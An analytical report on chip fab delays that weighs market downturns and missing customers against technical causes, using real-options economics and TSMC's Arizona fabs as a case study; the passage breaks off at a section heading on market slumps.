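# Market downturns and missing customers as causes of chip fab delays

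## How a fab is built and why its owner may choose to wait

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, the thin round slices that chipmakers later cut into individual chips. Companies usually announce a new fab with a date for the start of production, and that date often slips. Suppose a company breaks ground in 2022, promises chips for 2025 and ships them in 2028. Outsiders would find it hard to tell why. The fab may have needed the three extra years because builders fell behind, machines arrived late, or a new manufacturing process failed to produce enough working chips. Or the building may have been ready, but the company decided not to equip it because chip prices had fallen or no large buyer had signed up.

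A fab's lead time is counted here from groundbreaking to volume production (steady commercial output, as opposed to trial runs), including any period when the owner deliberately stopped or slowed the work. The technical lead time excludes that waiting, so it is how long the same project would have taken if nobody had held it back. The difference matters to anyone who uses past projects to predict future ones.

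Forecasters of AI progress are particularly interested in the technical lead time. Many of them discuss a takeoff, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement and, in some accounts, the growth of the whole economy. AI runs on chips, so the pace of a takeoff could depend on how fast companies add fabs. Buyers would presumably take every chip made during a takeoff, so fab owners would have little reason to wait. New fabs might then take less time than those built in years of weak demand, though they might take more if everyone builds at once and suppliers cannot keep up.

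### From bare ground to volume production

Crews generally build a fab from the bottom up and from the outside in, as an engineer at the design firm Jacobs explained in Semiconductor Engineering's *Building Smarter, Better Fabs*. They start by clearing and excavating the site, laying foundations and burying pipes. Next they put up the shell, the fab building before any production equipment goes in. Inside the shell they finish the cleanroom, the filtered and nearly dust-free space where the fab will process its wafers, and run the pipes, ducts and cables that will feed each machine.

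The production machines, called tools, arrive only after this. A large fab can hold 2,000 of them, with an average of 50 connections each, according to Herbert Blaschitz of the fab builder Exyte in Semiconductor Digest. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment Intel Ocotillo Appendices* lists about 2,700 pieces of equipment for each of two new Intel fabs in Arizona. Installation overlaps with qualification, in which engineers calibrate the machines and run test wafers until the whole line works to specification. Buyers may then run their own tests. Micron, an American memory maker, has said that customer qualifications at its new fab in Boise, Idaho, will follow the first wafers, TrendForce reported. In the last stage, the ramp to volume, output rises along with the yield, which is the share of chips that work.

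Good published figures for the length of each stage are hard to find. The fullest set is in Supplyics' *2026 Semiconductor Fab Construction Timeline and Global Capacity Utilization Analysis*, a vendor's guide with unsourced numbers. iFactory's *Semiconductor Fab Greenfield Planning*, another vendor's page, offers a rough cross-check. Both follow the sequence builders use, with the same three phases (base build, connecting systems and tool installation) as the contractor's account in JE Dunn's *Closing the Loop*.

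The cost estimates are somewhat better supported. Quartz (2026) puts the building at 20% to 30% of a plant's total cost. It cites an estimate by the publication Construction Physics that services such as air handling, exhaust and ultra-pure water make up close to two-thirds of the building's cost. Together, these figures imply that the bare structure accounts for about 7% to 10% of the total and the services for 13% to 20%. Most of the rest goes on tools.

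| Stage | Typical duration | Rough share of total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site work | Included with the shell; permits can add a few months | Included with the shell |
| Shell | 12–18 months | 7–10% |
| Cleanroom and services | 6–12 months | 13–20% |
| Tool installation and qualification | 6–15 months | 70–80% |
| Ramp to volume | 6–12 months | Mostly running costs, outside these shares |

Supplyics' stages take 39 to 57 months if done one after another, which fits Western experience. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* gives 40 to 50 months from the start of construction to volume production in Europe and more than 50 for some American fabs. It gives only 28 to 32 in East Asia, where builders must be overlapping the stages heavily or finishing each one sooner. Very little of this gap need come from waiting for buyers. McKinsey attributes the longest American cases to permitting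 and construction delays, and Blaschitz described a very large fab that was built in Taiwan in about 20 months, whereas a US fab usually takes 38 from permitting and design to the first wafers.

Estimates of build time also depend on where the count starts and ends. McKinsey Global Institute's *Semiconductors etching the new map of strategic supply* puts the time from the start of construction to initial production at only 12 to 16 months for fabs in mainland China and Taiwan, and 24 months for American and European ones. These figures exclude permitting and design, as well as any time after first output. They are also for plants that make chips at 28nm, an older and simpler process node (a generation of chipmaking technology, named for a nominal size).

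Micron's current projects show how much a "typical" schedule can vary. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* (2024) had construction of the first Boise fab beginning in 2024. By June 2026, Micron expected the first tools later that year and the first wafers in mid-2027, according to Construction Owners' *Micron’s Boise Megaproject Accelerates as First Chip Fab Nears Equipment Installation* (2026). That schedule allows more than two years for the building and cleanroom, then well under a year from first tools to first wafers. In Clay, New York, Micron plans to complete construction of a fab in 2028 and start production around 2030, according to Construction Owners' *Micron Keeps NY Fab on Track, Accelerates Idaho Expansion* (2025). The dates don't show whether the longer gap between construction and production in New York comes from engineering or from choice.

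### The cheapest place to stop

Estimates of the tools' share of cost vary widely. Deloitte, cited by Semiconductor Engineering, prices a leading-edge fab for 20,000 to 25,000 wafers a month at $10 billion to $12 billion, including $4 billion to $5 billion, or about 40%, for the building. The same article puts tool installation at 50% of the total. Blaschitz gives a cost of more than $20 billion for larger plants, with $4 billion to $6 billion for the facility, which makes the building's share 30% or less. Across the industry, the trade body SEMI expected companies to spend $110 billion on fab equipment in 2025 (*Global Fab Equipment Investment Expected to Reach $110 Billion in 2025*, 2025) and $36 billion on construction projects in 2024. The ratio is about three to one, though the years differ and the categories may too. On any of these figures, the tools are the largest item, and an owner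 commits to them late.

An owner is much better off pausing between building the shell and installing the tools than before or after. By then it has spent perhaps a fifth to two-fifths of the total and finished the slowest part of the job. eeNews Europe's *Intel sees fall in 2022, pulls back on capex* describes shells as having "the longest lead time but are a relatively small part of the investment". Pausing before groundbreaking saves all the money but leaves the whole lead time still to run when demand returns. Pausing after the tools are installed saves almost nothing, because the expensive machines age while idle and McKinsey estimates that much of the industry needs to use more than 75% of its capacity to be economically viable.

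At a financing cost of 10% a year, an empty $5 billion building costs its owner $0.5 billion a year. Idle tools worth $15 billion would cost $1.5 billion a year, plus any value lost as they age. This difference helps explain why, as Semiconductor Engineering notes, shells can sit empty through a downturn.

Companies treat the building and its equipment as separate purchases. When Intel sought US federal subsidies for its Arizona site, it requested money for buying and installing equipment but none for the fab buildings, according to NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment Intel Ocotillo*. An owner who pauses can stop at a bare structure or finish the cleanroom first. Finishing the cleanroom costs more, since a fab building's services cost more than its structure, but it lets the fab produce its first wafers sooner once work resumes.

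### The chip cycle and the need for committed buyers

Chip sales rise and fall in cycles, partly because fabs take a long time to build. When chips are scarce, prices rise and every producer has a reason to expand. The new fabs open years later, often at about the same time, when demand may have fallen. Prices then drop, producers cut their capital expenditure (capex, the money they spend on buildings and equipment), and the lack of new capacity leads to the next shortage.

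In October 2014 Samsung announced a plant that it expected to complete in the second half of 2017. Shares in its rival SK Hynix fell by more than 8% at one point that day, even though conditions for memory chips were good at the time. Fortune's *Samsung to spend $14.7 billion on new chip plant* (2014) explained that new capacity can be ominous for competitors in "a deeply cyclical industry".

How much an owner needs a named buyer before it equips a fab depends on what the fab will make. Memory chips follow common standards, so customers can easily switch suppliers. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement* describes memory as a highly competitive commodity market in which producers sometimes operate at a loss. According to the statement, Micron forecasts growth in the whole memory market, then calculates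 how many wafers would meet that demand and how much cleanroom it needs to make them. It doesn't need a commitment from any individual customer first. The memory maker's risk is the price of memory when the fab opens, and when it delays, it is usually because it expects that price to be low.

A foundry, which makes chips designed by other companies, is in a harder position because its customers must adapt each design to its process well before production. It cannot fill an empty fab by making a standard product and selling it at a discount. It needs an anchor customer, a buyer whose commitment is large enough to justify equipping the fab. When Intel set out to win foundry business, it reported that several potential customers were willing to pay in advance to secure capacity. Intel (2022) presented such committed volume as a way to reduce the risk of its investments. McKinsey Global Institute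 likewise finds that long-term customer commitments improve the business case, and names the lack of the visibility they provide as a key barrier for some European projects. CTech reported that Lip-Bu Tan, who became Intel's chief executive in 2025, went further and told staff that factories would grow "solely on volume commitments".

When a firm manufactures its own designs, its product divisions are the fab's customers and supply the demand forecast. The fab can lack work because the market is weak or because the next product is not ready. Expected market demand, rather than a missing contract, led Intel to announce a pause of about two years for projects in Poland and Germany. Its then chief executive told employees in September 2024 that the decision was "based on anticipated market demand" (Gelsinger, 2024, *A message from Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger*).

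These categories fit individual fabs better than whole companies. Samsung makes memory and also runs a foundry, while Intel makes its own processors and is looking for foundry customers. A delay at a Samsung memory plant therefore needs a different explanation from a delay at its foundry fab in Taylor, Texas. Samsung allowed for a delay in Taylor from the start. Its *Investment in Fabrication Plant* gave the second half of 2024 as the date for mass production but warned that the schedule could change with the market.

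### What waiting is worth

The owner of an empty shell can buy tools for it next month, in three years or never. Economists call this a real option, by analogy with the financial contract that lets its holder buy a share later at a fixed price. The standard treatment is Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It considers an investor who cannot recover the money once spent, does not know how the market will turn out, and is able to postpone. For this investor, a project's expected value must exceed its cost plus the value of the option to wait, which is lost on investing. The textbook rule, to invest whenever the expected value exceeds the cost, gives the wrong answer here because it leaves out that loss.

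Chip tools meet the conditions reasonably well. Owners can sell them second-hand, but in a slump other chipmakers will be selling too.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. A company has a finished shell and can fill it with tools for $15 billion. The equipped fab will be worth either $24 billion or $8 billion, with equal odds, and the company will know which in a year. The company's discount rate is 10%, meaning that $1.10 next year is worth $1 today. For simplicity, the fab's value at the time of ordering is the same whether the company orders the tools now or next year.

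If the company orders now, it pays $15 billion for something worth $16 billion on average, and the $1 billion gain justifies the order under the textbook rule. If it waits, it buys only in the good case, where it makes $9 billion. The good case has a 50% chance, so the average gain from waiting is $4.5 billion, or about $4.1 billion after discounting by a year. Waiting is therefore worth about four times as much as ordering now.

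The gain from waiting comes entirely from avoiding the bad case. Ordering now carries an even chance of losing $7 billion, an expected loss of $3.5 billion. Waiting avoids that loss but delays the good outcome by a year, which lowers the expected return by only about $0.4 billion. If an anchor customer signs a contract that guarantees the $24 billion, the owner has nothing left to learn by waiting. Ordering at once then yields $9 billion, while ordering a year later yields the same $9 billion discounted to $8.2 billion.

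| What the company expects | Order tools now | Decide in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of $24bn or $8bn | $1bn | $4.1bn |
| Even odds of $32bn or nothing | $1bn | $7.7bn |
| A contract that guarantees $24bn | $9bn | $8.2bn |

In the middle row, the average stays the same but the market is more volatile, and the value of waiting nearly doubles. Robert McDonald and Daniel Siegel (1986) showed this in a classic result: more uncertainty reduces investment today because firms wait for better prices before they commit. Without a contract, the chance of the good outcome in the original example would have to reach about 90% before ordering now beat waiting, which is far more confidence than a foundry has when it is merely hopeful about prospective customers.

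Firms build fabs in stages rather than buying them all at once, and Saman Majd and Robert Pindyck (1987) studied investments of this kind. In their model, a firm can spend only so much per year, can stop at any point and later resume, and earns nothing until the project is complete. Each dollar spent buys the option to spend the next one. As the work advances, less money remains to be spent, so it takes a weaker market to make the firm stop. Firms therefore have less reason to pause most building projects as they near completion. A fab with a finished shell is a partial exception. More than half of the lead time may have passed, but most of the money is still unspent, so the owner has almost as much reason to pause as at the start.

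The owner can also choose how fast to build. NIST's Boise assessment says that without a federal subsidy, Micron might still finish the fab with other funding "over a span of several years depending on market conditions". The project's lead time would then reflect the state of the memory market as well as the time needed for construction.

### Reasons to build early

The example leaves out the long delay between deciding to build and having capacity, which matters a great deal for fabs. An owner who waits for good news before building may finish after the good market has passed. Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange (1996) found that long construction lags can reverse the usual result, so that greater uncertainty speeds investment up. A firm that starts early can abandon the project if the news turns bad, which limits its loss. If the news is good, it has capacity when prices are high, and a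 firm that waited does not. Greater uncertainty therefore makes the good case better without making the bad case much worse.

*Explicit investment rules with time-to-build and uncertainty* (Aid, Federico and colleagues, 2014) reviews the models in which uncertainty encourages investment and finds that it does so only for certain ranges of the inputs, and by small amounts. In one simulation by Bar-Ilan and co-authors, a fivefold increase in uncertainty about demand moved the investment threshold by 1%. The paper also reports that later work has reconsidered the large effects that Majd and Pindyck found in the opposite direction. The precise numbers in either direction deserve little weight for fabs.

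Their own model is more useful here. It concerns power stations, which also take years to build and which owners cannot easily undo. The quantity to watch is committed capacity: plants already running plus plants under construction. Their rule is that committed capacity should never fall below

*expected demand at the time new plants would open − discounting bias − precautionary bias.*

The discounting bias arises because the investor pays today and earns only after the delay. It grows with the discount rate, the cost of capacity and the length of construction. The precautionary bias grows with how much demand fluctuates. Aid and co-authors find that when construction is long, fluctuations matter very little compared with the trend of demand growth, and misjudging the trend hurts an investor far more than misjudging the volatility. The reverse holds when construction is short.

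For chips, this suggests that an owner should use different criteria for the building and the tools. A shell and cleanroom take around two years, and the fab will not earn anything until well after that, so the decision to build them should follow the long-run trend. Tools take a year or so, and the decision to buy them can follow the market. The analogy is loose, since chip tools go out of date faster than power stations, but it leads to much the same conclusion as the option argument.

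Rivals are another reason to build quickly. Aid and colleagues, summarizing the literature, write that competition destroys the value of waiting, because an investor who holds back may find that someone else has met the demand. In the invented example, the good outcome is worth $24 billion. If a year's delay lets a competitor sign some of the customers, that value falls, but waiting remains the better choice until it drops to about $17.2 billion, a loss of almost $7 billion. A foundry with one possible anchor customer could quite conceivably lose that much.

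A fab's technology also ages during a delay. McKinsey Global Institute points out that producers who enter while a node is at the frontier get premium prices and years of improvement in yield, while latecomers must compete with fabs whose owners have already written off much of the cost. Slow construction and deliberate pauses both push a fab's revenue further into the node's decline.

### Shells ahead of demand

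Several large chipmakers compromise by starting the slow, cheap part of a fab early and delaying the expensive part. In 2022 Samsung called this "Shell-First". It would build cleanrooms regardless of market conditions and install equipment later, in line with demand. Intel adopted nearly the same policy. It said it was "aggressively building out relatively low-cost shell space" and would bring capacity into use depending on product readiness, market conditions, customer commitments and similar triggers. About 35% of its capex in 2021 went on infrastructure. Its chief financial officer, David Zinsner, told investors that equipping the space was the vast majority of the cost and would follow customer demand, Electronic Design reported.

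Building a shell early lets a company respond faster, but the benefit does not always justify the expense. Suppose the company in the invented example has no shell yet, and a shell costs $4 billion and takes a year to build. If the company builds it now, it can order tools as soon as the good news arrives. The venture is then worth about $0.1 billion, assuming the shell is worthless in a bad market. If the company waits for the news before building, the venture is worth $1.9 billion, provided that the good market is still there a year later. The discounting from a year's delay is therefore not enough to justify the early shell. Building early is worthwhile only if arriving a year late in a good market would cut the fab's worth by more than about $4.4 billion. But a dormant shell usually keeps some of its value, because the next upturn may fill it. If it keeps half, that threshold falls to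 about $2.2 billion. Building a shell early therefore makes most sense for companies that expect demand to return and expect to lose a lot of money if they are late.

Chipmakers that already had fab space have benefited from recent events. With AI driving a memory shortage, Samsung has brought forward cleanroom construction at its fifth Pyeongtaek fab in South Korea from early 2027 to the third quarter of 2026, according to Hornbeck (2026), in *Samsung speeds up construction of P5 cleanroom for HBM production*. The Financial News (2026) describes Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron as competing to secure finished cleanrooms because bare shells are no longer enough. Intel's equipment spending was rising in the first quarter of 2026 as its construction spending eased, and by midyear Tan had raised planned capex for 2026 to more than $20 billion, according to Moor Insights & Strategy's *Intel’s Leading-Edge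 Buildout Showcases What It Takes to Create a Modern Chip* (2026). Intel is nevertheless building its Ohio fabs slowly and can speed up if customers appear, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel delays $100 billion Ohio chipmaking site to next decade*.

Building shells early can inflate statistics on how long fabs take to build. A fab might need two years for its shell and cleanroom, stand empty for three, and then need another two for tools, qualification and ramp. The technical lead time is four years, and the customer whose order ended the pause waits two, but counting from groundbreaking to volume production gives seven. The more closely a company follows a shell-first policy, the larger this discrepancy can become.

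## How to tell a demand-driven delay from a technical one

Companies seldom publish the dates on which they stopped and resumed work on a fab, so outsiders have to infer the cause of a delay from what the company did and said. A delay is demand-driven if the fab would have stayed on schedule had buyers committed to its output, and technical if the schedule would have slipped anyway because construction, tools or the process were not ready.

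### Establishing what slipped

The size of a delay is worth checking before looking for its cause. Companies announce dates for several milestones, such as tool installation, first wafers and volume production, and news reports often call any of them the "opening". The original and revised dates are only comparable if they refer to the same milestone. The dates are also vague, since a move from "2024" to "2025" could be a few days or almost two years.

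A fab's plan may change after its date is announced, which makes that date a poor baseline for the new plan. TSMC, a Taiwanese company and the world's largest foundry, originally planned a single 5nm fab in Arizona. In 2022 it switched the fab to 4nm and added a second one next to it (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

Some fabs miss their announced dates because the dates were never realistic. Suppose a company promises volume production in the United States 30 months after groundbreaking and takes 50. If comparable American fabs take 48 months, only two months of the 20-month delay need a special explanation. The other 18 come from a promise that the company was unlikely to keep however many customers it had. The comparison should exclude fabs that were paused, since including them would lengthen the baseline and hide time spent waiting.

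### The counterfactual question

To test whether a lack of buyers caused a delay, imagine that just before the owner pushed back the date, customers had signed contracts for everything the fab could make, at prices that covered its costs. The supply of workers, the permits, the subsidies and the suppliers' delivery times stay the same. The owner may react to the contracts, for example by paying overtime or flying in crews, because such reactions are part of the effect of having committed buyers. Only this fab gets the contracts, because if every fab got them at once, they would all compete for the same builders and tools.

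The condition about prices matters most for subsidized fabs. On TSMC's *Q2 2023 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2023), an analyst asked whether wafers would cost 50% more to make in the United States than in Taiwan, as the company's founder had said. Mark Liu, then chairman, said the founder was right at current costs and that subsidies and tax credits were meant to cover the gap for about the first five years. Buyers who would commit at Taiwanese prices might refuse at American ones. The owner of a fab in that position would say it lacked subsidies, but it would be just as accurate to say it lacked customers willing to pay the full cost.

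### Six tests

Nobody can observe whether a delayed fab would have stayed on schedule if demand had been stronger, so analysts have to infer the cause from indirect evidence. Six kinds of evidence are usually available, and all of them can mislead.

The stage at which work slowed can help identify the cause, because waiting costs least after the shell is built and before the tools arrive. An owner who stops then may well be waiting for demand, whereas one who falls behind while pouring concrete or after the tools arrive more likely has a practical problem. But a cleanroom can also sit empty because tools are late, installers are scarce, or the schedule includes a gap. TSMC has applied for a tax break on a possible fab in Texas, with construction from 2027 and commercial operations in 2031. It would spend $8.6 billion on buildings and other property and $14 billion on tools, mostly in 2030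 for the tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*. A building there could therefore be empty in 2029 and still be on schedule.

Tool orders are more direct evidence. An owner who cancels or postpones them while the builders are on time is choosing to wait. Outsiders rarely see the orders for a single fab, though, and usually have to rely on capex guidance, a company's forecast of its total capital spending. A cut in guidance may concern another fab, or it may be a result of the delay, because a fab that is short of electricians also spends less that year. When TSMC lowered its guidance in July 2023, an analyst asked how much spending the Arizona delay was pushing into the next year. Wendell Huang, the chief financial officer, replied that it moved some but not a big part.

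A company with idle capacity elsewhere loses little by opening a new fab late, while one whose fabs are full loses sales every month. A delay at a company with full fabs is therefore probably technical. But companies report average utilization, which may not reflect demand for the new fab's chips. A foundry's older lines may be idle while its newest are overbooked, or its existing lines may be full while nobody wants the process planned for the new fab. Location can also matter, since spare capacity in Taiwan can't serve a customer who insists on chips made in America.

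Comparing a delayed fab with the same firm's other projects helps to separate general causes from local ones. If all the projects slow at once, the likely causes are a weak market or a shortage of cash. If one fab slows while the others carry on, the cause is probably specific to that fab, but it may still be a lack of customers rather than a technical problem. A fab can also be short of engineers because managers moved them to another site that they considered more important.

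A company's explanation deserves more weight when it is embarrassing. A foundry that admits it has no customers for a new fab hurts its share price and its bargaining position, so the admission is probably true. Blaming the labor market or the government does much less damage and may even help during subsidy negotiations. A convenient explanation can still be correct, but it needs other evidence to support it. The executive's original words are also worth checking, because news reports shorten them and sometimes merge two causes or two fabs.

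Finally, the project's pace after demand returned is some evidence of the cause. If the owner promptly resumed work or brought the date forward, it probably had some slack. However, a speedup doesn't prove that anyone held the project back before. The owner may have paid for extra shifts because it had eager customers, subsidies may have arrived in the meantime, or crews may have gained experience. A failure to speed up is ambiguous too, because an owner that delayed its tool orders for a year still has to wait for the tools.

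A slump can affect three of the six tests at once by emptying a company's fabs, reducing its capex and slowing its other projects, so simply counting the results would be a mistake. A result is useful for telling the two causes apart if it would be surprising under the rival explanation. In 2023, when TSMC expected foundry revenue across the industry to fall by a mid-teens percentage, spare capacity and lower capex would have been unsurprising even at a company whose new fab had purely technical problems. It would be much harder to find a technical explanation for an owner who left a finished cleanroom empty and then ordered tools in the month a customer signed.

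### Labels for causes, and a rule for mixed cases

The labels "demand-driven" and "technical" are too broad for recording cases, because each covers causes that a boom would affect differently. The scheme below uses seven labels instead.

| Label | When it applies | Would committed buyers have removed the delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Market-wide downturn | Sales or prices are falling for most producers of that kind of chip | Yes |
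| Missing customers | Too few buyers have committed to this fab, whatever the state of the market | Yes |
| Shortage of cash | The owner wants to continue but cannot pay | Often, if buyers pay in advance or lenders accept their contracts |
| Permits or subsidies | The owner lacks an approval or is holding out for public money | Not for permits; sometimes for subsidies |
| Labor | Too few people have the skills to build the fab or install its tools | Mostly not, though the owner might have paid to bring in more |
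| Supplier congestion | Tools, materials or builders are late because many fabs need them at once | No |
| Process trouble | The manufacturing process does not yet yield enough working chips | No |

Permits and subsidies share a label because both depend on governments, but a record should state which was missing. Process trouble needs careful labeling because it can also cause a lack of customers, who avoid foundries with poor yields. The main label in such a case is process trouble, since customer contracts would not have made the chips work.

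Many delays have several causes, and companies often name more than one. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Evertiq's *Intel pushes back opening of Ohio plant to 2026*, attributed Intel's Ohio delay to both "market challenges" and slow federal grants. In these cases, the main label should go to the cause whose removal would have saved the most time. Other causes that probably made a difference can be listed as contributing causes.

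When causes overlap, only the delay that committed buyers would have prevented should count as demand-driven. Suppose a fab has no installers for nine months and no customer for 15, starting on the same day. Contracts would have saved six months, so that part is demand-driven and the other nine months are technical. If the installers were missing for 15 months and the customer for nine, none of the delay is demand-driven, even if the owner was in no hurry. This rule counts the overlap as technical, which is right for estimating how fast the fab could have been built with buyers waiting. It can overstate the technical part if the owner made little effort to find installers because it had no customer.

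Often no one knows how much of a delay each cause accounts for. Each cause's share should then be given as a range, which may run from zero to the whole delay, with a level of confidence. Confidence should be low when the only evidence is what the company said, and higher when its spending or construction work fits the same explanation.

### TSMC's first Arizona fab

TSMC's Phoenix site is a good case for these tests because the company's executives discussed it publicly every quarter. TSMC started building there in April 2021. In December 2022, it planned to begin making 4nm chips at the first fab in 2024 and 3nm chips at the second in 2026, investing about $40 billion in total, according to its 2022 annual report. TSMC then moved dates both earlier and later.

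| Date of statement | First fab | Second fab |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
| July 2023 | 2025 | No change mentioned |
| January 2024 | First half of 2025 | 2027 or 2028 |
| January 2026 | In volume production since the fourth quarter of 2024 | Second half of 2027 |
| October 2026 | In volume production | Third quarter of 2027 |

The original date for the first fab was ambitious but possible. It allowed between 33 and 44 months from the start of construction, depending on when in 2024 production began. That is a little longer than the East Asian fabs in McKinsey's comparison took, and shorter than the slowest American ones took. Liu called the schedule "aggressive" when he announced the delay in July 2023.

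His explanation was that too few local workers had the specialized skills to install equipment in a chip fab, so TSMC was sending experienced technicians from Taiwan to train them. The stage of the work supports this explanation, because the fab was entering the phase in which crews handle and install the most advanced tools, when waiting for the market is expensive. A company content to be late would also have had little reason to pay to fly in technicians. McKinsey describes the same problem across the United States, which had not built fabs on this scale for decades, so a growing number of projects rely on crews with little experience of them.

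Other evidence from the same period is consistent with weak demand as a cause. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 12.0 million 12-inch wafers in 2023, down 21% from 15.3 million in 2022, according to its *Quarterly Management Report* (2024). In July 2023 it expected its revenue to fall by about 10% that year and its capital spending to be toward the low end of its $32 billion to $36 billion range. AI chips were already selling well, but C.C. Wei, the chief executive, said that TSMC had no trouble making enough wafers for them. The shortage was in advanced packaging, the later step that joins finished chips together. TSMC would therefore have lost few sales by starting late in Arizona.

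Liu also had a motive to stress labor, because the difficulty of building in America was part of TSMC's case for a subsidy. He told analysts on the same call that the company was trying to get "the maximum government subsidy". TSMC's fab in Kumamoto, Japan, stayed on track for late 2024, which is some evidence against a general slowdown, but the comparison with Arizona is limited. TSMC owns the Kumamoto fab jointly with Sony's chip unit and the car-parts maker Denso, so the fab had both an experienced local workforce and partners with a use for chips, either of which Arizona may have lacked.

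We can be fairly confident that labor was the main cause of this delay, though the market-wide downturn may have contributed. Committed buyers might have persuaded TSMC to fly in more installers sooner, but there is no sign that TSMC was holding the fab back.

The delay also turned out to be shorter than announced. In the letter to shareholders in its annual report for 2023, TSMC still expected volume production to begin in the first half of 2025. The fab began volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, about 42 to 44 months after construction started and within the calendar year originally planned. Either the installation problem eased faster than TSMC expected or the revised date included a safety margin. Recording the July 2023 announcement as a one-year delay without checking the outcome would overstate the delay.

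### Three explanations for the second fab's slip

In July 2023, The Hill noted that Liu had not mentioned any change to the second fab's timetable. Six months later he moved it from 2026 to 2027 or 2028, and news outlets gave different reasons. Evertiq reported that a shortage of specialist workers had forced the delay. Bloomberg's *TSMC's Second Factory in Arizona Delayed as US Grants Remain in Flux* and Toh's CNN report, *TSMC says its $40 billion chip project in Arizona faces a further delay*, both emphasized unsettled federal subsidies.

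In the transcript published by Insider Monkey, Liu told an analyst that the shell was under construction but that TSMC was still discussing which technology to put in it, which had to do with how much the US government would provide in incentives. He added that what gets loaded into most overseas fabs is "a decision of customers' demand in that area at that timing". His answer supports both incentives and demand as explanations, and doesn't mention labor. TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility* (2024) also quotes his remarks about technology and incentives. Evertiq also gave the fab's earlier date as 2025 rather than 2026, which suggests that it had confused the second fab with the first.

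Labor could still have contributed indirectly. The original plan put two years between the fabs, and the analyst had asked whether that gap would remain now that the first was late. If the same crews had to finish the first fab before equipping the second, a first fab in 2025 would imply a second in 2027, and only the possible further slip to 2028 would need another cause. This explanation became weaker once the first fab started in late 2024, because a two-year gap would then have allowed the second to start in late 2026.

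Process trouble doesn't explain the delay well. TSMC was already making 3nm chips in volume in Taiwan by July 2023, with what Wei called good yield. It was also not unusual for TSMC to leave a fab's process undecided. Liu said on the January 2024 call that the company's first fab in Kaohsiung, in southern Taiwan, had once been meant for 28nm or 7nm chips and would now make 2nm ones. TSMC seems willing to start building a fab and wait to choose its process until it knows more about what customers want.

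A market-wide downturn doesn't explain the slip well either, because TSMC was considering new fabs elsewhere while it delayed this one. Wafer shipments in the last quarter of 2023 were still 20% lower than a year earlier, but TSMC forecast revenue growth of about 20% for 2024 on the strength of AI, according to Lincoln Daily News' *TSMC bullish on AI demand, forecasts 20% revenue growth this year*. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the company was considering another 2nm fab in Kaohsiung and a second fab in Kumamoto.

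The remaining explanation is the terms on which TSMC could fill this fab. The delay came while the shell was going up and before TSMC had chosen a process, so it could not yet have ordered a full set of tools and could still wait at little cost. Liu's reference to incentives should count for less because TSMC was negotiating for them. Bloomberg also quoted him as saying that overseas decisions depend on customer needs and government support, but this is little evidence about this delay because he had said nearly the same thing in July 2023. His remark that customers decide what gets loaded is better evidence because it did less to help his case with the government.

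The main cause is best labeled as subsidies, with missing customers as a contributing cause and labor as a possible one. The evidence that TSMC had a choice is moderately strong, but the evidence for how much subsidies and customers each influenced that choice is weak. The distinction may not mean much, since a large enough subsidy or a high enough price from customers would have filled the same gap.

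Comparing the two fabs gives a rough estimate of how much of the second fab's delay was deliberate. TSMC had started building it by December 2022, so production in the third quarter of 2027 would come at least 55 months later. That is about a year longer than the first fab took on the same site, even though crews had since gained experience there. Some of the difference may reflect the greater complexity of 3nm production, so a year is closer to an upper estimate of the deliberate delay than to a central one.

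### What changed when AI demand rose

TSMC did bring the second fab forward. In January 2026, Wei said on TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that construction was complete and that strong customer demand had led the company to move production up to the second half of 2027. The previous plan had been 2028, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), which reported that American clients had urged TSMC to hurry. By October the date was the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). That is two to five quarters earlier than the previous plan, depending on which part of 2028 TSMC had in mind.

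This is good evidence that the 2028 date depended on demand, but weaker evidence about the original slip, because TSMC may have sped the project up through extra effort rather than by ending a pause. The company's total spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025, with $60 billion to $64 billion planned for 2026. Demand for 3nm chips was also unusually strong. TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but it made an exception for 3nm, according to TrendForce's *TSMC N3 Tightens on AI Demand* (2026).

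Wei described the building as complete in January 2026, but the tools were not due to start moving in until the fourth quarter, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). Buyers were pressing TSMC, so a lack of customers can hardly explain the gap of about nine months. The cleanroom may still have needed work, or TSMC may have timed its tool orders for the old 2028 schedule and been unable to get them much sooner. In the second case, an earlier decision to wait would still have been delaying the fab after the reason for waiting had gone.

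The acceleration extended beyond this fab. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC was pulling forward existing schedules "to the extent possible, both in Taiwan and in Arizona". The third Arizona fab broke ground in April 2025, and Chen gives September 2027 as the date for its first tools. TSMC had planned to start volume production there by 2030. Industry estimates, not TSMC's own, now put the start at 2028 at the earliest, according to UDN's *台積電衝先進製程…台美大進擊 法人看好「技術領先、贏者全拿」優勢*. The fourth fab went from permit applications in January 2026 to site preparation by July.

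Demand has not removed the local obstacles. According to UDN, Wei has said that TSMC is expanding faster in Taiwan than overseas and that the American site faces labor shortages and air-pollution rules. TSMC also still makes its plans conditional on the market. In July 2026 it announced a further $100 billion for Arizona, enough for perhaps four or more additional plants. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei was asked when they would open and said the schedule "will depend on the market situation".

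## Fabs paused in market downturns

TSMC's delays in Arizona had several possible causes, and weak demand was never clearly the main one. Deliberate delays are easier to identify when the whole chip market slumps, because several companies stop work at about the same time and their falling sales explain why. The most recent slump began in 2022 and hit memory chips hardest.

### Prices, losses and spending cuts

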